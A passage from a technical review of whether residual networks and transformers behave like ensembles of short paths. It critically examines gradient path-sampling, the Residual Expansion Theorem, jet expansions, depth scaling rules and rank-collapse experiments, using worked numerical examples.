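The formula has n − 1 and k − 1 because the first layer has no skip connection. β increases with the size of the network's weights. In a very deep network, nearly all the weight in the formula falls on paths whose length is close to β/(1 + β) of the full depth, the same expression as p in the simple model. With a common way of setting the initial weights, β equals the probability that a neuron is active. If half the neurons are active, the dominant paths go through a third of the layers.

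Larger weights increase β and shift the balance towards longer paths. In networks with batch normalisation, increasing the learned scale of each block's output has the same effect. Littwin and Wolf argued that training increases these scales once short paths have reduced the loss about as far as they can, because longer paths then dominate the gradient. They derived this for a network with a single skip connection, a small learning rate and scales that start at a stationary point of the loss.

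The spin-glass model also needs strong assumptions. It treats the inputs to different paths as independent, although many paths start from the same input. It assumes that the network has relatively few distinct weights, spread evenly across its connections, and that their total size is fixed. It also assumes that each neuron is active or inactive independently of the others. Littwin and Wolf acknowledged that their main assumptions "do not hold" and that they adopted them to make the analysis possible.

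In a 10-layer residual network trained to tell apart 50 artificial clusters of points, the batch normalisation scales rose steadily during training in every layer except the first. In a network without batch normalisation, the weights grew instead. Both results agree with the theory, but neither directly measures path length.

Scaling up the block outputs may not lengthen the paths by much. If all the blocks multiply their outputs by λ, the running sum grows too, and normalisation then shrinks the effect of each later block. Under De and Smith's assumptions, block ℓ contributes λ²/(1 + ℓλ²) of the variance just after it, which is at most 1/ℓ. In a 54-block network, the average path length weighted by variance would rise from 3.6 at λ = 1 to at most 4.6 as λ grows.

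A bigger increase would require later blocks to grow faster than earlier ones, or the weights to become organised in a way that random weights are not. Both could happen in training, and the growth in block outputs that Jastrzębski and colleagues observed is compatible with a bigger increase. Repeating the path-sampling experiment at several points during training would test this directly. Even if the effective paths do get longer, the measurements by Veit and colleagues suggest that they are still well below half the network's depth at the end of training.

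### Shattered gradients

Vanishing gradients may not be the only reason plain deep networks are hard to train, because training still fails when suitable initial weights keep the gradient's average size the same at any depth. Balduzzi and colleagues attributed this to shattered gradients, meaning that in a deep plain network even similar inputs have almost unrelated gradients. Training averages gradients over many examples, so unrelated gradients largely cancel, and a step that helps with one input may not help with similar ones.

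"The Shattered Gradients Problem" first demonstrated the effect in small networks that take one number as input and return another. As the input changed, the gradient of a shallow network changed gradually, while that of a 24-layer plain network resembled white noise. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network kept some of its structure. In a plain network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with each layer, falling to 1/2ᴸ after L layers.

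In a residual network, the correlation depends on path length. It halves only when a path goes through a block, so a path of length k has a correlation of 1/2ᵏ. Without normalisation, all paths have equal weight on average, and the correlation for the whole network is

Σₖ C(L, k)(1/2)ᵏ / 2ᴸ = (3/4)ᴸ

For 54 blocks the correlation is about 0.0000002, so skip connections alone do not preserve it. With batch normalisation, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of about 0.1 for a 100-layer residual network, or 0.7 if each block's output is also multiplied by 0.1.

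These results fit the evidence for short paths. Averaging 1/2ᵏ over the path lengths implied by De and Smith's calculation gives 0.11 for 100 blocks, in line with the value from Balduzzi and colleagues. Normalisation puts most of the weight on short paths, which also have more consistent gradients. Shattering also suggests that the path-sampling experiment overstates the role of long paths in training. That experiment measured gradients at the input, where each image has its own gradient. A weight update averages gradients over images, which would cancel more of the inconsistent gradients from long paths.

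Balduzzi and colleagues also found a way to keep gradients consistent without short paths. Their "looks linear" initialisation pairs neurons with mirror-image weights so that their nonlinearities cancel at the start of training. With it, they trained plain networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10 to accuracy comparable to that of residual networks. A plain network of that depth with ordinary initialisation did worse than a linear classifier, which scored 40%. The networks were deliberately narrow and the experiments preliminary, but they show that a gradient can train a network through a single very long path. The dominance of short paths therefore results from how residual networks are built and initialised, rather than from depth alone.

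### Gradients in language models

In *DropBP*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2024) repeated the path-sampling experiment on LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 32 layers and therefore 64 blocks. They took 100 measurements for each path length. The gradient again shrank as paths got longer, and shorter paths accounted for most of the total. The result has the same weakness as the original because they also multiplied average norms by the number of paths.

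*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures how a small change early in a language model affects the final state of the residual stream. If the effect travelled mainly along the path that skips every block, changes in all directions would survive about equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the effective number of surviving directions was only about 7. In OLMo, another language model, the number was about 326 before training and fell during training.

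Sensitivity in these trained models therefore comes overwhelmingly from paths that go through at least one block. These paths may still be short, because a single block that strongly amplifies a few directions could produce the same collapse. The measurement rules out dominance by the path of length 0, but not by paths of length 1 or 2.

Woo and colleagues used their finding to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning. Their method runs every block in the forward pass but skips a random selection in the backward pass. They tested it by fine-tuning all the weights of LLaMA2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Skipping 87.5% of the backward computation left the average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 44.7%. At that rate, only about eight blocks on average pass back gradient.

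This is weaker support for short paths than it seems, because the model had scored 45.7% before fine-tuning. A test on which fine-tuning brings no improvement can't show whether the missing gradients mattered. The training curves for the 70-billion-parameter version are more informative. The loss fell almost as fast per step as in normal fine-tuning when half of the backward computation was skipped, but more slowly when 75% or 87.5% was skipped.

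Two methods that skip layers in both the forward and backward passes lost more than 5% in accuracy while using 75% of the normal computation. Skipping layers only in the backward pass kept accuracy close to normal with 56% of the computation. Woo and colleagues attributed the difference to the large changes in the model's output when layers are missing from the forward pass. A pretrained model can thus be fine-tuned without most of its backward paths, even though it still needs the skipped blocks to make predictions.

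## Theory: when a network is a sum over its paths

The gradient is a sum over paths, so researchers can measure it one path at a time. A network's output is also a sum over paths only if its blocks are linear. Several papers propose formulas that extend this sum to nonlinear networks, but these formulas either require the blocks to be weak or attribute to short paths effects that depend on the rest of the network.

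### Linear networks and gradients

In a linear residual network, block ℓ multiplies its input by a matrix A_ℓ. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, write the output of such a network with L blocks as

U(I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A₂)(I + A₁)Ex

The encoder E turns the input x into the first state of the residual stream, the decoder U turns the last state into logits, and I stands for the skip connection. As in the earlier example with three blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives exactly one term for each of the 2ᴸ paths. Each term is what the network would compute if it had only that path. Adding up all the terms with k block matrices gives the exact contribution of paths of length k. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, an earlier version of the same work, that the matrices are the same for every input, so the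 size of a path's matrix could measure its importance.

The derivative of a nonlinear network has the same form. By the chain rule, the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the first (the Jacobian) is

(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

where J_ℓ contains the derivatives of block ℓ at the input it actually receives. This product also expands into 2ᴸ terms, and these are the gradient paths that Veit and colleagues sampled. However, each J_ℓ depends on a state that the whole network up to that point has produced. A gradient path that skips block 3 still uses the derivatives of block 4 at an input that includes block 3's output. Chen and colleagues therefore describe gradient paths as "not independent computational input-output paths through the nonlinear network".

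### Where the sum breaks down

Nonlinear blocks make it difficult to write a network as a sum over its paths, because f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b) when f is nonlinear. For example, suppose a network has two blocks and an input of 2. Block 1 multiplies its input by −1/2. Block 2 is a ReLU, a nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Block 1 outputs −1, so block 2 receives 2 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. The final state is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

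Running the four paths separately and adding the results gives 3 instead. The path through block 2 alone gives ReLU(2) = 2, and the path through both blocks gives ReLU(−1) = 0. The third column of the table shows a different way of splitting the output that gives the right total.

| Path | Run separately | With the ReLU held open |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Block 1 only | −1 | −1 |
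| Block 2 only | 2 | 2 |
| Block 1, then block 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Without linearity, only the input and the L block outputs are sure to add up to the final state. The network with 54 blocks has 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths but only 55 of these terms. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues noted that the number of terms grows linearly with depth in the forward direction and exponentially only for gradients.

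A transformer layer's output is x + Att(x) + MLP(x + Att(x)), because the MLP receives the sum of x and the attention output. Writing it as x + Att(x) + MLP(x) + MLP(Att(x)) makes the same mistake. The unraveled view is still a correct drawing of the computation, because its branches meet at the input of each copy of a block, but the output need not be the sum of what the branches would produce separately.

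### Holding the nonlinearities fixed

A ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so for any one input it acts like multiplication by 1 or 0. In the example, block 2 receives a positive number and acts like multiplication by 1. If that factor stays fixed, the network is linear and the four path terms add up to the correct output. Littwin and Wolf used this idea in their theory, where a path counts only if every neuron along it is active.

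Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied a similar method to whole language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He ran a model on a piece of text and recorded the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function. Holding these constant left a linear map from the token embeddings to the output, which reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. In principle, this map can be expanded into one term for every path, so the output is a sum over paths when these quantities are held constant.

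However, the constants come from a full run of the model, so the map is accurate only for the text used in that run. Suppose block 1 in the example multiplied its input by −2 instead of −1/2. Block 2 would then receive −2 and output 0, and the term for "block 2 only" would fall from 2 to 0, even though that path skips block 1. A large term for a short path therefore doesn't show that the path would contribute the same amount without the other blocks.

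There can also be several ways to choose the constants. Many MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden held one constant and treated the other as the signal, but swapping their roles could also reproduce the output. The two choices trace the signal through different weights and could give different estimates of how much each path contributes.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

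Another approach is to treat each block as a small correction and approximate the network with a Taylor series. Dherin and Munn, in *On residual network depth*, multiply every block's output by a number λ, so that block i turns a state z into z + λFᵢ(z). Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives the result of n such blocks as

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ_{i<j} Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms of order λ³ and above

For two blocks, the derivation takes one step. Block 2 receives z + λF₁(z), and for small λ its output is approximately its output at z plus its derivative times the change in its input:

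F₂(z + λF₁(z)) ≈ F₂(z) + λF₂′(z)F₁(z)

Multiplying by λ and adding the result to the state gives the theorem for n = 2, and each further block works the same way.

The first-order terms apply every block directly to the original state z. The second-order terms describe how block i changes what block j does, but they are not the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)) that the word "path" suggests. Suppose z = 1, block 1 outputs 1 and block 2 squares its input. With λ = 0.1, block 2 receives 1.1 and adds 0.1 × 1.21 = 0.121. Running block 2 separately gives 0.1 on the original state and 0.001 on block 1's contribution of 0.1. The missing 0.02 is the theorem's second-order term, which comes from the cross term 2ab in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

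The example also has a third-order term of 0.001, although the network has only two blocks, so the power of λ no longer matches path length from the third order onwards. Dherin and Munn note that these higher orders involve higher derivatives of the blocks and are much harder to interpret.

### Training with weaker blocks

Dherin and Munn used the theorem to explain why very deep residual networks need normalisation. The number of terms doubles with each block, so the output can grow out of control unless something shrinks them. Normalisation does this, but a small enough λ should work too. To test this, they trained networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks on CIFAR-10. Each block had two convolutions with a ReLU between them, and all blocks had the same resolution. The table gives the best test accuracy across a range of learning rates.

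| Scaling of block outputs | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

Scaling alone made the deep networks trainable, as predicted. At 100 blocks, scaling by 1/√n matched batch normalisation, while scaling by 1/n was 1.5 points worse. The 1,000-block networks had half as many channels as the others because of memory limits, so part of their lower accuracy may come from the smaller width.

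Batch normalisation shrinks block outputs by a factor of about √n at the start of training, so the row with λ = 1 and batch normalisation is close to the row for 1/√n and doesn't show what happens without scaling. When De and Smith replaced normalisation with a learned multiplier, starting it at 1/√n worked about as well as starting it at 0, even though at 0 every path through a block contributes nothing at first. The path lengths at the start of training therefore don't determine what the network can learn.

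Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n is less accurate because it suppresses the higher-order terms too much. A further experiment on a 16-block network partly supports this. Accuracy rose as they increased λ from 0 to 1/√n, and training failed at every larger value they tried. However, a larger λ also makes the single-block terms larger and gives the weights more influence over the output, so the improvement need not come from longer paths. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may explain some of the failures.

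### Does the theorem verify the ensemble view?

Dherin and Munn say their formula verifies the ensemble view, and that adding depth is mathematically equivalent to enlarging the ensemble. The theorem is correct for smooth blocks, but it supports this conclusion only in a weak sense.

The theorem describes what happens as λ approaches zero in a network of fixed depth. Standard residual networks have λ = 1, where the theorem gives no reason to ignore the higher-order terms. Consider three blocks with F(z) = z² − z. Each block turns z into z², so an input of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. In the expansion at λ = 1, the zeroth-order term is 2, the first-order terms total 6 and the second-order terms total 18. These sum to 26, so about 90% of the output comes from terms of third order and above. Deleting any one block reduces the output from 256 to 16. The theorem applies equally to this network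 and to one whose blocks are nearly independent, so having such an expansion doesn't show that a network behaves like an ensemble.

The members of this supposed ensemble are also unusual models. The first-order terms apply each block directly to the encoded input, but in a trained network the fiftieth block has only received states that the previous 49 blocks have modified. The theorem doesn't show that this block would do anything useful with the encoded input. It also doesn't show that the terms make independent errors, which is the reason for averaging models in an ordinary ensemble.

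The case for the ensemble reading is stronger when λ = 1/n, because the first-order part becomes an average over n blocks and its size doesn't grow with depth. The reading then describes networks deliberately built from weak blocks. But applying it to an ordinary trained network would require evidence that the low-order terms alone reproduce the network's predictions, which the CIFAR-10 experiments didn't test.

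### How scaling sets path length

If every block, before scaling, passes on a signal of about the same size as its input, a path of length k contributes an amount proportional to λᵏ. This is the same simple model as for gradients, with λ as the factor per block. There are C(n, k) paths of length k, and for small k this is close to nᵏ/k!. With λ = 1/n, their combined size is then at most about

(nᵏ/k!) × (1/nᵏ) = 1/k!

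The terms of order 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have relative sizes of 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24. Paths of length 3 or less make up 98% of the total, and the average length is 1 however deep the network is. *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derived this pattern and used it to motivate comparing a very deep residual network with a network with one hidden layer.

The result depends on how strong the blocks are. If each block multiplies the signal by c/n, the paths through k blocks have a total size of cᵏ/k!, and the average path length is c. With c = 10, a typical path goes through ten blocks. Scaling by 1/n stops path length from growing automatically with depth, but training can still increase it by increasing c.

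With λ = 1/√n, the average path length is nλ/(1 + λ) if the terms all point in the same direction. If their directions are random, λ² replaces λ, as in the calculation for shattered gradients. The table shows the results for 100 blocks and the factor by which the signal grows from the first state to the last.

| λ | Average length, random | Growth, random | Average length, in step | Growth, in step |
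|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 10³⁰ |
| 1/√n = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 14,000 |
| 1/n = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

If the terms are random, scaling by 1/√n keeps the signal stable with an average path length of about 1, while with 1/n the blocks barely change the signal. If the terms point in the same direction, 1/n keeps the signal stable, while 1/√n gives longer paths and makes the signal grow explosively. Dherin and Munn's explanation for the success of 1/√n relies on the number of terms, which amounts to assuming that they point in the same direction. Under that assumption, the signal in their 1,000-block network would have grown by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³ at the start of training. Since the network trained without normalisation, its terms probably combined more like random ones, at least at first.

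Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version of this contrast in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*. With independent random weights, a very deep network has a stable and non-trivial output only if λ shrinks like 1/√n. If λ shrinks more slowly, the signal explodes, and if it shrinks faster, the input passes through nearly unchanged. If the weights instead change smoothly from one block to the next, the critical scaling is 1/n. Successive blocks then push the state in similar directions, so their outputs add up, whereas the outputs of independent blocks partly cancel, much as in a random walk.

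Looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, show the two cases side by side. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, analysed a linear block with a random weight matrix W, applied N times with multiplier c. Every path of length m then gives the same vector, cᵐWᵐ times the input, so paths of equal length are perfectly in step. In a very wide network, they contribute

C(N, m)²c²ᵐ

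to the squared size of the output. With N independent blocks, they contribute only C(N, m)c²ᵐ. Wang and colleagues also measured transformers before training. Without scaling, the outputs of 64 independent stacks of 12 layers were nearly at right angles to each other, while the outputs of one stack applied 64 times were all positively correlated. They recommend multiplying block outputs by 1/N for the number of loops and by 1/√L for the number of distinct layers.

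For ordinary transformers, researchers haven't settled on either scaling. *Don't be lazy* (2025) argues for 1/L because, under 1/√L, the blocks of a very deep network become close to linear in what they learn. In a block with two weight matrices, a training step changes the output through each matrix separately and through the product of the two changes. The separate and joint effects shrink at the same rate with depth under 1/L, but under 1/√L the joint effect shrinks faster by a factor of √L, which is 10 for 100 blocks. Later studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that learning rates transfer between depths under both scalings, with slightly lower loss for 1/√L in two settings. Scaling affects both what each block can learn and how many blocks a typical path goes through, so comparing accuracy can't separate the two.

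### Paths after training

These calculations mostly describe networks with random weights. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) studied trained image networks, measuring each block's Jacobian without the skip connection and identifying the directions it stretches most. Before training, these directions were unrelated from one block to the next. After training, they lined up across blocks, and an image's hidden state moved along a nearly straight line in steps of similar size. The alignment disappeared when Li and Papyan removed the skip connections, and became stronger with stochastic depth.

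The blocks also became weaker with depth. In a network of 16 blocks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest stretching factor of block i was close to 1/i from about the sixth block onwards. If all 16 blocks followed this rule and were perfectly aligned, the average path along the shared direction would have length

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/17 ≈ 2.4

This is the same sum as for an untrained network with batch normalisation, where the squared size of the signal shrinks by 1/i in block i. Therefore, even if training aligns the paths' contributions, it need not make the paths much longer, because it can also weaken the blocks.

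The evidence is limited because Li and Papyan didn't test transformers and used strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and, they found, strengthens alignment. For images on the boundary between two classes, the stretching factors no longer fell with depth, which implies longer paths for the hardest cases. Alignment fits poorly with a diverse ensemble, because paths that all push in the same direction don't cancel each other's errors. It fits better with repeated refinement of one estimate.

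Deep networks may nevertheless benefit from averaging across blocks. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) proves that, with scaling proportional to 1/L, an infinitely deep residual network trains as if it were also infinitely wide, whatever its actual width. Many neighbouring blocks act together like one very wide layer. The limiting model is still a differential equation, in which the state at each depth depends on the states before it, so depth provides both averaging and composition.

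*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes much of the benefit of depth in language models to such averaging. Loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, just as the squared error of an average falls in inverse proportion to the number of independent estimates. The paper's account is also compatible with composition. In its example, recalling a fact requires two groups of layers with different functions, and averaging could happen within each group. Such a model could tolerate the removal of single layers and still depend on paths that go through both groups.

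### Jet expansions

The Residual Expansion Theorem approximates every block around the original input. Chen and colleagues' jet expansions allow approximations around other points and track the error exactly. A jet is a Taylor series that stops after a chosen order k, treated as a function. At order 0 it is the original function's value at a chosen centre. At order 1 it also includes the slope at the centre, multiplied by the distance to the actual input.

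Take two blocks again, with x₀ as the encoded input and x₁ = f₁(x₀) as the output of block 1. Block 2 receives x₀ + x₁. Chen and colleagues approximate its output by a weighted average of two jets, one centred on each part of the sum:

f₂(x₀ + x₁) ≈ w₀ · Jᵏf₂(x₀) + w₁ · Jᵏf₂(x₁)

The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The jet centred on x₀ represents the path through only block 2, and the jet centred on x₁ represents the path through both blocks. The stream now has four parts: x₀, x₁ and the two weighted jets. Repeating the procedure for the decoder, which is also nonlinear because of the final normalisation, gives one term of the output for each of the four paths. In a network of L blocks, the full procedure gives 2ᴸ terms. The remainder is the true output minus the sum of these terms, so the terms and the remainder always add up to the output exactly.

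Chen and colleagues proved that first-order jets can make the remainder zero in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. In the earlier example, block 2 receives 2 and −1. The first-order jet centred on 2 is 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which is the correct output, and the jet centred on −1 is 0. Giving all the weight to the first jet therefore makes the remainder zero.

But this jet, labeled "block 2 only", contains the −1 from block 1. At order 1 and above, each jet uses its block's full input, including the parts that its path is supposed to skip. Choosing the right weight also required knowing that the sum was positive. The expansion is exact because its terms contain information from the rest of the network.

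The split between paths can also be arbitrary. Suppose block 1 outputs 1 instead of −1, so that block 2 receives 2 + 1 = 3. Both first-order jets now equal 3, and any pair of weights gives the correct answer. The short path appears to account for all of block 2's output if w₀ = 1, and the long path does if w₀ = 0. For linear networks, regrouping the pieces inside the jets by where they came from recovers the unique sum over paths. For nonlinear networks, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that expansions are not unique and that the remainder depends on the choice of order and weights.

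The remainder also need not vanish as k increases. A Taylor series is most reliable near its centre, but each centre here is only one part of a sum, and the sum may lie far from it. Chen and colleagues therefore present jet expansions as a way to rewrite a network for interpretation, and don't claim that the expansions approximate it to a guaranteed accuracy.

In an appendix, they argue that jets give the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues a theoretical basis. Deleting a block corresponds to an expansion of order 0 around the state before that block, and the gradient paths are the first-order part of an expansion at every block. They also suggest that splitting each term by order would reveal an ensemble with more than 2ᴸ members. These results describe the earlier experiments in a common notation, but don't show that the members are independent or that any of them predicts well. The jet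 of a plain network would also have a first-order part.

### Why a close match does not make short paths sufficient

Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity to test how well jet expansions match the logits of GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B on 100 sentences. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The average similarities were mostly between 0.85 and 1. For one sentence in GPT-Neo, the similarity was 0.993, and the expansion gave the same most likely next token as the model at every position.

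These tests expanded only the decoder. The joint jet lens uses the outputs of the individual blocks as centres, while the iterative jet lens uses the state of the residual stream after a given layer. At order 0, the iterative jet lens is the same as the logit lens, a popular tool that applies the decoder to intermediate states. In both methods, the centres come from a normal run of the model, so each one can still mix paths of many lengths. A close match therefore shows that the decoder's calculation splits up well, but not how long the paths to each block's output are.

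The expansion also uses the model's own output in two ways. From order 1 upwards, each jet includes the distance to the true final state, and Chen and colleagues could choose the weights for each input to minimize the remainder. Both help bring the result close to the logits, and neither would be available to a network with only short paths.

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure for logits. Adding the same large number to every logit in both vectors leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but pushes the similarity towards 1. For example, the logits (11, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, yet they favour different tokens. Doubling all the logits makes the model much more confident, which can change its loss considerably, but the doubled logits still have a similarity of 1 with the originals.

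Chen and colleagues also extracted paths that really are short. Their jet bigrams follow a single token from the embedding to the logits, directly or through one MLP, without attention. Because these paths depend on only one token, one can calculate their output for the entire vocabulary without running the model on any text. Some have recognisable functions. In OLMo-7B, for example, the path through the third MLP favours adding "-ing" to the current word. When Chen and colleagues removed such MLPs, the logits for the matching suffixes fell, although removing an MLP also cuts every longer path through it.

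They expect the remainder to be large for these paths, because a language model does much more than predict each token from the one before. The expansions that match the model closely thus contain the results of long computations, while those with only short paths are not expected to match it. Testing whether short paths are enough would require calculating their terms without states from the full network, then measuring how well those terms predict the next token.

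## Isolating attention paths of a single length

Jet expansions don't show whether short paths can make good predictions by themselves. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already tested this more directly on small transformers. They trained each model normally, split its output into paths through individual attention heads, and measured how well paths of a single length could do the task alone. Short paths did much better than long ones, so Dong et al. concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. They suggested that long paths do worse because repeated attention makes all tokens alike.

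### One path for every choice of heads

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of the token vectors, multiplied by a weight matrix. If the rows of X are the token vectors, head h outputs PₕXWₕ. Row i of the attention matrix Pₕ contains the weights that token i gives to every token, which add up to 1. Wₕ combines the head's value and output weights. A layer with H heads and a skip connection computes

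X + Σₕ PₕXWₕ

The skip connection acts like an extra head that returns each token's own vector, so every layer offers H + 1 routes. Take two layers with one head each, and write P and W for the first layer and P′ and W′ for the second. The output is then

X + PXW + P′XW′ + P′PXWW′

with one term for each of the four paths. In a network of L layers, a path of length l enters l of the layers and uses one head in each, so there are C(L, l)Hˡ paths of that length. The table gives the counts for the two shapes of network that Dong and colleagues tested.

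| Path length | 6 layers, 2 heads | 6 layers, 3 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 60 | 135 |
| 3 | 160 | 540 |
| 4 | 240 | 1,215 |
| 5 | 192 | 1,458 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| Total | 729 | 4,096 |

The sum is exact for a network of attention layers without MLPs or normalisation, because such a network is linear once the attention matrices are fixed, apart from biases, which add the same vector to every token. As with Golden's linear maps, the matrices come from a run of the full network, so a path that passes through only layer 6 still uses an attention pattern that the first five layers helped determine.

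Counting each of a layer's H heads separately makes the average path longer, because a path picked at random then goes through a head in H/(H + 1) of the layers on average, instead of half.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Average path length | Paths that enter every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 12 | 5.5 | 62% |
| BERT (base) | 12 | 12 | 11.1 | 38% |
| MobileBERT | 24 | 4 | 19.2 | 0.5% |
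| GPT-3 | 96 | 96 | 95.0 | 37% |

Dong and colleagues plotted these distributions for several architectures, including T5 and the vision transformer ViT. They suggested that models dominated by long paths, with GPT-3 as the extreme case, are less efficient. They noted that DistilBERT and MobileBERT, both designed to be efficient, have some of the most diverse path lengths.

The counts are weak evidence for this. BERT and DistilBERT have the same number of heads per layer, so the average path enters 92% of the layers in both. The counts also depend on how the heads are divided. Splitting a head into two that share its attention pattern and each take half of its value weights lengthens the average path without changing what the network computes.

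### Why repeated attention makes tokens alike

Dong and colleagues measured how different the tokens are by subtracting from X the single vector x that best approximates all its rows:

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones. If res(X) is zero, all token vectors are identical and the matrix has rank at most 1, so the loss of differences between tokens is called rank collapse. A model in this state can't give different tokens different labels.

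For a network of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, they proved that

‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4Hβ/√d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖res(input)‖^(3ᴸ)

The norm is the geometric mean of the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and β is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (2025) states the one-layer version with an extra factor that depends on the attention weights, so the constant is best treated as approximate.

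The powers of 3 appear because each layer roughly cubes the differences between tokens. If every token had the same attention pattern, all of them would receive the same average, and the differences would disappear in one layer. Differences remain only to the extent that the patterns differ. An attention score compares two tokens, and adding the same amount to all of one token's scores doesn't change its softmax weights. Of what remains in the scores, only a product of two differences can vary from token to token, so the patterns differ by an amount of order ‖res(X)‖². The vectors being averaged differ by an amount of order ‖res(X)‖, and multiplying the two gives the cube.

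Averaging with fixed weights would typically shrink the differences between tokens by a constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks them faster because similar tokens also have similar attention patterns. Let s be ‖res(X)‖ multiplied by the square root of 4Hβ/√d. By the bound, s after L layers is at most its starting value raised to the power 3ᴸ. If s starts at 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73 after one layer, 0.06 after three and less than 10⁻¹¹ after five. If s starts at 1.1, the bound grows with depth, so the theorem guarantees collapse only if the weights or the initial differences are small enough.

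Experimental results were consistent with this. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to prevent this, although they had never received such inputs in training. Dong and colleagues also trained a single layer to move two points along circular arcs, then applied it repeatedly. Without a skip connection or MLP, the points converged. The convergence became hard to see as the hidden dimension rose from 32 to 128, which also increased β.

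Dong and colleagues expected long paths to shrink the differences between tokens in the same way, because a path of length l averages the tokens l times. But the cubic rate doesn't carry over to paths in a network with skip connections, where the attention patterns depend on the whole residual stream. The stream can keep its tokens distinct, so the patterns need not become more alike from layer to layer. The differences between tokens along a path would then typically shrink by a steadier factor, or hardly at all. For example, a head that attends only to the previous token moves every vector along by one position, so several such heads in sequence still leave most tokens with different vectors.

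### Scoring paths of one length

To test whether long paths are less useful, Dong and colleagues chose three tasks that require a label for every token. In the memorisation task, the model learned random binary labels for 500 English sentences of 128 tokens each. In the sorting task, it received eight letters drawn from an alphabet of ten and predicted each letter's place in alphabetical order. In the third task, it received ten random points in a square and predicted which lie on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them all.

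All three models had six layers. After training the models normally, Dong and colleagues randomly sampled paths of a given length, added up their outputs, normalised the sum and used it alone to predict the labels. They repeated this five times for each of several sample sizes.

| Task | Heads per layer | Width | Training examples | Accuracy of length-1 paths | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
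| Memorisation | 2 | 250 | 500 | above 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sorting | 2 | 48 | 1,000 | above 0.6 | 0.125 |
| Convex hull | 3 | 84 | 10,000 | above 0.65 | about 0.6 |

Accuracy fell as the paths got longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. This downward trend was consistent across model sizes. Paths of length 0 contained no useful information about the task, probably because they can't combine information from different tokens, as Dong and colleagues suggested.

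The convex hull result is the weakest of the three. When ten points are drawn at random from a square, about six lie on the hull on average, so a model that labels every point as on the hull scores about 0.6. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between short and long paths was smaller on this task, but noted that the results for long paths varied much more between samples.

### Do the scores imply an ensemble of shallow networks?

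The experiment shows that a few short paths can make useful predictions without the others, which the gradient measurements could not show. It is much less informative about long paths, partly because there are so many. In the models with two heads, ten sampled paths would cover most of the 12 paths of length 1 but only 4% of the 240 paths of length 4.

This matters if many long paths each carry a little information. Suppose each path of length 4 adds 0.1 to the score of the correct answer, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With two possible answers, the sum of ten paths would favor the correct one about 62% of the time, while the sum of all 240 would favor it about 94% of the time. Summing every path of a given length would avoid this problem, and it would have been feasible in these models, which have at most 1,458 paths per length.

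A low score also doesn't show that the rest of the network can do without a group of paths. Because the paths trained together, long ones may learn to correct the short ones. Suppose that short paths favour the correct answer by a margin of 1 on eight out of ten tokens and the wrong answer by 1 on the other two. Long paths favour the correct answer by 2 on those two tokens and by 0.5 on three of the other eight, but favour the wrong answer by 0.5 on the remaining five. The short paths alone score 80% and the long paths alone score 50%, which is no better than guessing, but adding their margins gives a score of 100%. Removing the paths of one length and keeping the rest would reveal this dependence, but Dong and colleagues only kept one length and removed the rest.

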